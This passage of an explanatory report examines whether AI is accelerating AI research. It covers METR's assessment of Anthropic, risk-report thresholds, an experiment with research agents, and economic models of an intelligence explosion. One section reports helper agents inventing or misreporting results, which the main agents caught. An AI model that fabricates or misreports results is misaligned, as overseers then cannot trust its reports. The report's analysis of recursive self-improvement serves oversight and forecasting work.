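Even after months of first-hand experience, the programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, since it tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on projects that their maintainers already knew extremely well. By February, METR (2026) was using newer data on how AI speeds up programmers. The trial is still a good reason not to take a poll at face value, though an error of that size is too small to turn a true uplift of one into a reported twelve.

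People can mean different things by productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among users of AI tools was that they worked 3 times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected this gap, because people may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. If Anthropic's twelvefold figure overstates value in the same proportion, the real gain in value would be between about 5.6 and 8 times. That is still in the range Cotra calculated, but the correction assumes Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered.

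The same people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. Their answers were fairly consistent with one another, but METR doubted the size of the estimates, and consistent answers can share the same bias.

Records of code don't rely on people's memory, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of useful work. In METR's July note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code since 2021–2024, Thomas Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had given researchers a more than twofold uplift under every economic model he tried, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because AI can easily write long-winded code.

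Discoveries are a better measure of research than lines of code or opinions because they are closer to the final product. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. But AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a public count of new algorithms could miss much of the acceleration that METR was later allowed to see at Anthropic. More discoveries in cybersecurity or mathematics would show that AI is useful for discovery, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next model.

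### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

METR's assessment followed a dispute about how well Anthropic was monitoring this risk. In February 2026 the company published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

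Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

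Anthropic did address acceleration in its next risk report, in August. It stated publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall acceleration had passed two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

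In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

A doubling of the pace of progress matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research,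 not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the week METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and it is measured against the average rate over a period, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If the base period was unusually slow, the true ratio under the policy would be lower still. But the policy only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. METR sees no obvious bottleneck over the next twelve months, so Anthropic would be applying a stricter test than its policy sets if it waited for an estimate clearly above two.

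McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against the policy and what further steps it is taking on safety and security. Anthropic has every measurement METR saw and can decide how many to release, so its analysis could make the acceleration much easier for outsiders to check.

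## Which parts of AI research still need people

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet people still took part in every area of research that the company measured. The work people keep limits how much further AI can speed up research. If people did a share *h* of the original work at their old speed and AI did the rest instantly, researchers could produce at most 1/*h* times as much. That limit is 10 times if people keep a tenth of the work and 100 times if they keep a hundredth, so automating the last few human tasks can increase output more than automating all the earlier ones did.

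This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code.

### An experiment with unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests of whether AI can do a whole piece of research. The test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character.

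Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments on rented chips, its own computer and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed there, which he called a kind of "proof by example".

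Kirgis and his colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and found most of the same faults. The Claude agents had left more than half their $3,000 unspent, but the GPT agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only two questions, in five runs including two pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not give up, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result. Some of the lead researchers, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team released the reviews and most of the records so that others could check its interpretation.

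The agents also had far less time than the original authors, who worked for months. The difference probably mattered less, because the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices and reasoning, and the Claude agents had resources left over.

Stronger models have come out since. But on 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so these tasks are only a rough guide to work inside an AI company.

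### From the question to the next training run

**Choosing the question** is still mostly a job for people, who supplied the questions in the experiment and also do so at the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by stage of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a decision may take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

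**Designing the experiment** went well at first and then badly. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small data sets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, each hasty rejection left them with less interesting ones.

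AI can do nearly all the work of **coding and running** experiments. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of what broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The team had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that connected Claude to its tools. Beforehand, nine of eleven team members had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

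OpenAI's experience is similar. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

**Interpreting the results** was harder. Each agent could ask another copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded to fatal objections much as they did to minor ones, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, they reported their negative results honestly, and the main agents caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result.

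If AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research, developers could use its judgements as a training signal to improve its research quickly. Kirgis and his colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

**Deciding what enters the next large training run** also remains with people. OpenAI says people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But in July the company said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and his colleagues note that the models' 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. A bad choice for the main run can waste weeks on thousands of chips, so a company might keep people in charge of it even after AI became equally good at choosing.

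### How the companies measure automation

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the August results, on which the shares below are based.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
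|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | None |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. If the ratings are sound, people at Anthropic have moved quickly from directing much of this work to supervising it. But Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to help make them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

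AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it relieves the bottlenecks in research. That share could rise because AI takes on extra tasks that nobody bothered with before. And "supervises" could describe a person who glances at a finished result or one who catches an error that would have ruined it.

By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs. This figure has a similar weakness because it measures who wrote the code, but not who decided what the program should do or who checked it.

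OpenAI said in September that it had reached a milestone by building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. In OpenAI's records from the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

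So the intern can do a day's work, but usually with some help. The records don't distinguish small hints from major interventions. An agent that needs one sentence of advice in eight hours saves a researcher most of a day, but one that needs constant attention may save very little.

### Fifteen minutes or sixteen hours

Naam estimated from the same records that OpenAI's models have an 80% time horizon of only about 15 minutes on real research. Even on tasks that would take a person less time, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

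METR's figures are far higher. It put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model's 50% horizon was "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months earlier, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. METR can't reliably measure how far the best models exceed 16 hours until it has longer tasks and a reliable estimate of how long skilled people take to complete them.

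Part of the gap between METR's three hours and Naam's 15 minutes comes from how each treats human help. METR gives a model a self-contained task and leaves it alone. At OpenAI, a researcher can watch the agent and interrupt, and Naam's estimate counts only successes without an intervention. If an agent would have finished alone in an hour, but the researcher saw a quicker way after ten minutes and told the agent, the task would not count as an unaided success.

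In real tasks, a researcher may also leave requirements unstated, or want code that fits with what colleagues have written. An agent can pass an automatic test and still produce something the researcher has to redo. METR's number can therefore overstate how long people can leave an agent unattended, and Naam's can understate what the agent can do.

Anthropic has warned about similar comparisons. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, it explains that METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. METR's hours also measure how long a person would take to do a task, not how long the agent works. When Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, 99.9% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lasted less than about 42 minutes.

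Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that difference to fully explain. His better evidence is the trend within OpenAI's own records, which avoids most of these problems. Success rates in those records generally rose between January and July, but these include tasks completed with help. The unaided horizon in July was close to the average for the whole period. Agents may therefore have become more useful to researchers without becoming much more independent.

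### Research taste

According to gentic.news, Anthropic described research taste, which includes recognising a dead end, as people's remaining advantage, at least for now. The company also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

Taken at face value, this means AI has already overtaken Anthropic's researchers at one part of research taste, choosing the next step in a session. That is a small choice, made after someone has decided what the session is for. An agent can make many sensible small choices on a project it should abandon. The agent working on tables did something similar when it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had 110 hours left before its original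 deadline.

Kirgis and his colleagues disagree about why the agents' attempts failed. Some blame a lack of creativity or judgement, and others think the agents got stuck on their early conclusions. If the second explanation is right, the fix might be fairly simple, such as giving the problem to a new copy of the agent that hasn't seen the failed attempts. The agents could have done this but rarely did.

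But simple remedies had not worked by then. The team told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring, but they still committed themselves too early. After the pilot runs, the team also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the agents' instructions and the software around them. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, one of the mistakes it was supposed to correct.

AI needs less taste when a computer can score each attempt, and Kirgis and his colleagues list several successes on such tasks. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and the agents beat the human baseline.

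Wen and colleagues applied the same approach to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Their automated researchers looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. On a limited version of the task, the agents did better than the people they were compared with.

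That result is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research once someone has defined success. It doesn't show that AI could have picked the problem or judged whether a higher score would make a real system safer. Comparing AI with people on a fixed score doesn't test the ability to choose the score, however many people take part.

The share of research that agents can take over therefore depends largely on how AI companies make progress. If most progress comes from thousands of measurable improvements, agents with modest taste could do a large part of the work. If it depends more on rare ideas, such as using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, a shortage of taste would hold research back much longer. Kirgis and his colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

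### Do the mathematical proofs carry over?

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best reason to think that AI's remaining weaknesses will not last. OpenAI reported a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and Claude and Levent Alpoge reportedly proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

The Riemann proof is written in Lean, so a hidden gap is much less of a worry. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians meant and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. Both proofs address Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards those prizes only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof. Neither proof could have met those conditions by December 2026.

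Even if both are correct, they test only part of what a researcher does. People chose these questions long ago (Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859), and everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. Naam groups formal mathematics with chess and Go, where a machine can generate unlimited practice and check the results without waiting for people or the physical world. He doesn't think superhuman ability in mathematics implies superhuman judgement elsewhere.

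AI research has no equivalent of a finished proof, so researchers have to decide whether the results of a small experiment justify running a larger one. The agents in the Kirgis experiment were worst at this kind of decision. They gave up on promising ideas after weak tests, then drew sweeping conclusions from the failures.

But the proofs weaken one explanation for those failures, that AI can't sustain a long and difficult project. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, far longer than the Kirgis agents spent exploring. This supports Patel's view, quoted in Noahpinion, that persistence will take AI a long way in AI research, at least where tests are reliable enough to show an agent that it hasn't finished. OpenAI also used about 10,000 agents at once, far more than $3,000 could buy. More money alone would probably not have gotten the two rejected papers accepted, since the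 Claude agents stopped with most of their budget unspent.

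## Whether the feedback could sustain itself

If AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed, better software would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software again. According to 80,000 Hours, much then depends on whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Some short algebra shows why a small difference in that improvement leads to very different futures.

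### A simple model

Let *S* be software efficiency, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let *I* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research so far. With both set to 1 at the start, the model assumes that

*S* = *I*^*r*.

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Doubling total research makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only 1.6 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7.

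A fixed team of people adds the same amount to *I* every month. Each month's work is then a smaller fraction of the total, so the percentage growth of *S* slows down whatever the value of *r*. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI does the research, however, software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each month grows in proportion to *S*:

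d*I*/d*t* = *cS*,

where *c* is a constant. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of *S* = *rc* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).

Each doubling of *S* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays steady if *r* is 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

Comparing the amount of work with the number of AI researchers gives the same result. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. At *r* = 2, the work rises by 41% each time, so each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. At *r* = 0.7, the work rises 2.7-fold, so each doubling takes about a third longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

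| Doubling of *S* | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Total for these five (32 times) | 17 | 20 | 30 | 59 |
| Total for an endless series | 20 | 29 | No limit | No limit |

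The last row means that at *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, including the first six months. Mathematically, *S* becomes infinite at the end of that period.

No real process would reach that point. At *r* = 2, the tenth doubling would take eight days and the twentieth about six hours, which leaves little time to train anything. Software also can't become more efficient than the best possible program for the job, and *r* would probably fall as researchers used up the easier improvements. The model is most useful for the first several doublings. Five doublings in 17 months would make software 32 times as efficient, which would be a dramatic change even if progress stopped there.

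Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Suppose doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and *r*, measured from past growth, is still 2. The threshold stays at 1, but the endless series takes about 38 months instead of 20.

On the other hand, the model counts only extra copies of the same researcher. A company could also make its AI cleverer, so Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats models of this kind as something of a lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI research from each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Better technology does both, but the second effect matters most before AI has taken over all the research. In that period the gain depends on how many tasks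 AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the tasks left to people hold up the rest. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies these three features as decisive in any field of research.

### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has seen AI do all the research, so economists estimate *r* from years when people did nearly all of it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise the survey as finding that returns high enough for an explosion are possible, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies by field. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, so they had no obvious reason to leave the possibility open.

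Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did a similar study for Forethought in 2025. According to the paper on recursive self-improvement that Wu wrote with Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists, both studies found that past software progress would not have accelerated by itself with a fixed number of researchers. An explosion would need the extra feedback from AI doing research.

Garicano and Imas's conclusion that ideas are probably getting harder to find doesn't show that *r* is below 1, because *r* depends on how fast they get harder to find. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, but progress accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the work required. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner.

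When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also list several estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values of *r* when divided by this growth rate of effort.

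| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining (learning to predict text), small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, frontier-sized models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 |

The economists reasonably use the middle row, but the other rows cover nearly the whole range from feedback that quickly fizzles out to the explosive growth in the first column of the earlier table. The estimate of effort adds more uncertainty. If effort had only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of 1.6.

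These estimates can also credit research with gains that came from better data. Economists usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute. That remainder can include better training data, which companies often buy, as well as better ideas. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, the estimates may overstate *r* for AI systems that have to do research with existing data, unless they can also produce good data themselves.

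Past values of *r* may not apply now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than it was historically unless efficiency is also growing much faster.

### Compute for experiments

So far the model has included labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ), which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%.

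When σ is above 1, enough clever planning can replace almost any number of experiments. When σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Cotra's square-root formula has a σ of exactly 1. The manufacturing estimate of *ρ* = −0.4, which implied that output could grow to at most about six times its present level, corresponds to a σ of about 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require in each case if chips stay fixed. In terms of *r*, their conditions are:

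| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| σ equal to 1, labour and compute equally important | *r* above 2 |
| σ below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

The condition in the middle row is hard to meet. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling in that row takes 12% more time than the last, whereas it took 21% less when labour was the only input. The condition in the last row is even harder to meet, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

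They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on a good as its price falls must be substituting it for something else. On this reading, σ is 2.58, well above 1, and compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

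Their second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier may require an experiment nearly as large as a frontier model, and frontier models have grown enormously. Each experiment therefore became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments as the price rose, so they probably can't do without them. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the left and right shoes.

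The two answers come from the same spending, so they differ only in what they assume researchers need. That assumption also affects one reply to the compute objection, which is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. The reply fails if every useful experiment has to be at frontier scale, because better algorithms also raise the effective size of the frontier model. An AI that could reliably predict large-scale results from small tests would avoid this problem, which is one reason research taste matters so much.

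Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with a later Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

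The more favourable result is also uncertain, because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ in the first calculation fell to 0.89, just below 1. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, but a σ below 1 would make compute a bottleneck.

Compute for the final training run might also limit progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been much larger for big models than for small ones. If better methods work only in ever larger training runs, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of usable methods, and the software feedback would stop. But researchers may have found such methods because companies kept giving them more compute. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need additional compute.

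### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, Wu and colleagues combine these pieces into a test that uses the ECI. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. That is close to an intelligence explosion as defined here, although they reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

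(returns to research effort) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as efficiency grows) > 1.

They set the first at about 1 because efficiency and effort both tripled. They take the third from the historical relationship between compute and ECI scores, in which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

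Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave little benefit when Sonnet was released and a fourfold benefit by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so they judged the feedback still too weak.

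On these figures, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two, while Naam thinks it is too weak by a factor of five to ten. Much of the difference could come from the fourfold gain, which the economists consider very likely too high. If the true gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, then each point added only 2 to 4% and the loop is roughly three to seven times too weak.

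But the 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point could have risen recently. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, each of the later points would have added about 19%, enough to pass the test. Anthropic's staff have since reported that their uplift doubled within a few months. To pass at 15% per point, uplift would have to double within about five points. Anthropic's recent rate on its own index is 29 points a year, or five points in about two months. If the two indexes are comparable, the reported doubling was probably a little too slow to pass.

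The choice of *r* matters just as much. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. The conclusion that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on both a middle estimate of algorithmic progress and doubtful reports of productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They saw no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

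Acceleration could also begin and then fade, because AI might be good at improving only some parts of the software. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI quickly exhausts improvements of this kind and further gains then depend on progress in the parts it can't improve.

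Their test leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data, and these make AI better still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, shows that this economic feedback can combine with feedback between different fields of research to overcome diminishing returns. So a software loop that had only 0.7 of the strength it needed could still be part of a larger loop that passed the threshold. But the larger loop would run more slowly, since a company has to earn or raise the money and then wait for the chips.

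### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

These models treat growth as smooth and leave out a delay, the generation time. An AI has to finish building a successor, or at least a useful tool, before anyone can use it to make the next one. Ord's paper examines what happens to growth towards infinity when the model includes this delay.

Suppose each generation takes three months. Two years would then include only eight generations, and each would improve AI by a finite amount, so capability would still be finite at the end, however large the improvements were. If the first generation made AI twice as capable, the second 4 times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times, the doubling time would fall from three months to about eleven days. The curve would be very steep, but it would never reach a vertical asymptote, the point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite.

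To reach one, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that this requires two things:

1. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they shrink too slowly.
2. The improvements must add up to more than any finite amount, although each can be smaller than the last.

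Both conditions must hold. Even enormous improvements don't help unless the generations get short enough, in which case tiny improvements suffice.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that meets both conditions. He imagined computers that did the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and their speed would become infinite after four years. His example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which would require *r* to be infinite in the model above.

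Forecasters have mostly overlooked growth that is faster than exponential but leaves AI's capability finite on every future date. Capability would grow this way if it rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, with the rate continuing to increase by ten percentage points a month. In the usual economic equation, the rate of progress is a fixed power of the current level, and any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord finds a narrow range of cases that stay finite in more general smooth equations. Once he includes a generation time that can't fall to zero, they become the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

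He doubts that any important generation time could come close to zero. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, those gains should soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases. It starts at the pace that human researchers set, then accelerates as AI shortens each generation. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster but steady exponential, and eventually it levels off at some ceiling. The second phase would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, but it would end sooner than the smooth models imply.

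The second phase could still be fast. If each doubling in the first column of the earlier table is one generation, and no generation can take less than a month, progress would follow the table almost exactly for six doublings, or about 18 months. After that it would double every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until something else stopped it. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

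### Which measurements would decide it

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics of recursive self-improvement "poorly understood" and suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", regularities that would let researchers predict how far the feedback will go. AI companies hold most of the data needed to find them.

The most useful figure for estimating *r* would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024. Outsiders can't calculate it well because companies rarely say how much compute they used to train recent models. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues also ask for the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and running AI agents, because without them nobody can say how fast total research effort is growing. They found no public data on the share spent running AI agents.

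The gain in research per index point is the least certain number in their test. A randomised trial could measure it by giving some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, then comparing what they achieved over several weeks. This would avoid much of the bias in staff surveys, although researchers would know roughly which model they had. A company that repeated the trial with each new model would learn whether the gain was rising.

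To find out whether labour can replace compute, a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest running the experiment with AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would be cheap, but it should use larger multiples than two. If labour and compute are equally important, doubling the researchers raises output by 41% when σ is 1 and by 38% when σ is 0.7, and no manager could tell these apart. With 100 times the researchers, output would be ten times as high when σ is 1 and about four times as high when σ is 0.7.

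Ord wants leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. If these kept falling with each model, faster growth could continue for longer than if they had already levelled off. He warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't become infinite, because that depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached. Governments and companies have more need to know whether each of the next five or six doublings will come sooner than the last, and current measurements are much better evidence about that.

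The most direct test would be to hold a research group's staff and compute constant for a year or two while giving it each new model as it came out. If the group's improvements in software efficiency kept speeding up, AI would be causing the acceleration. A leading company is unlikely to restrict its whole research programme this way while its rivals buy more chips, but it could run the test with one team.

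## How fast an industry run by machines could grow

Industrial feedback can work without new ideas because it consists mostly of copying, whereas software feedback has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding them. Two identical sets of mines, power plants and factories should produce twice as much as one. Today the copying stops when companies run out of people to staff the next factory. If AI-controlled robots did the work, each factory could help build the workforce for the next, and output could keep doubling as long as materials and energy lasted.

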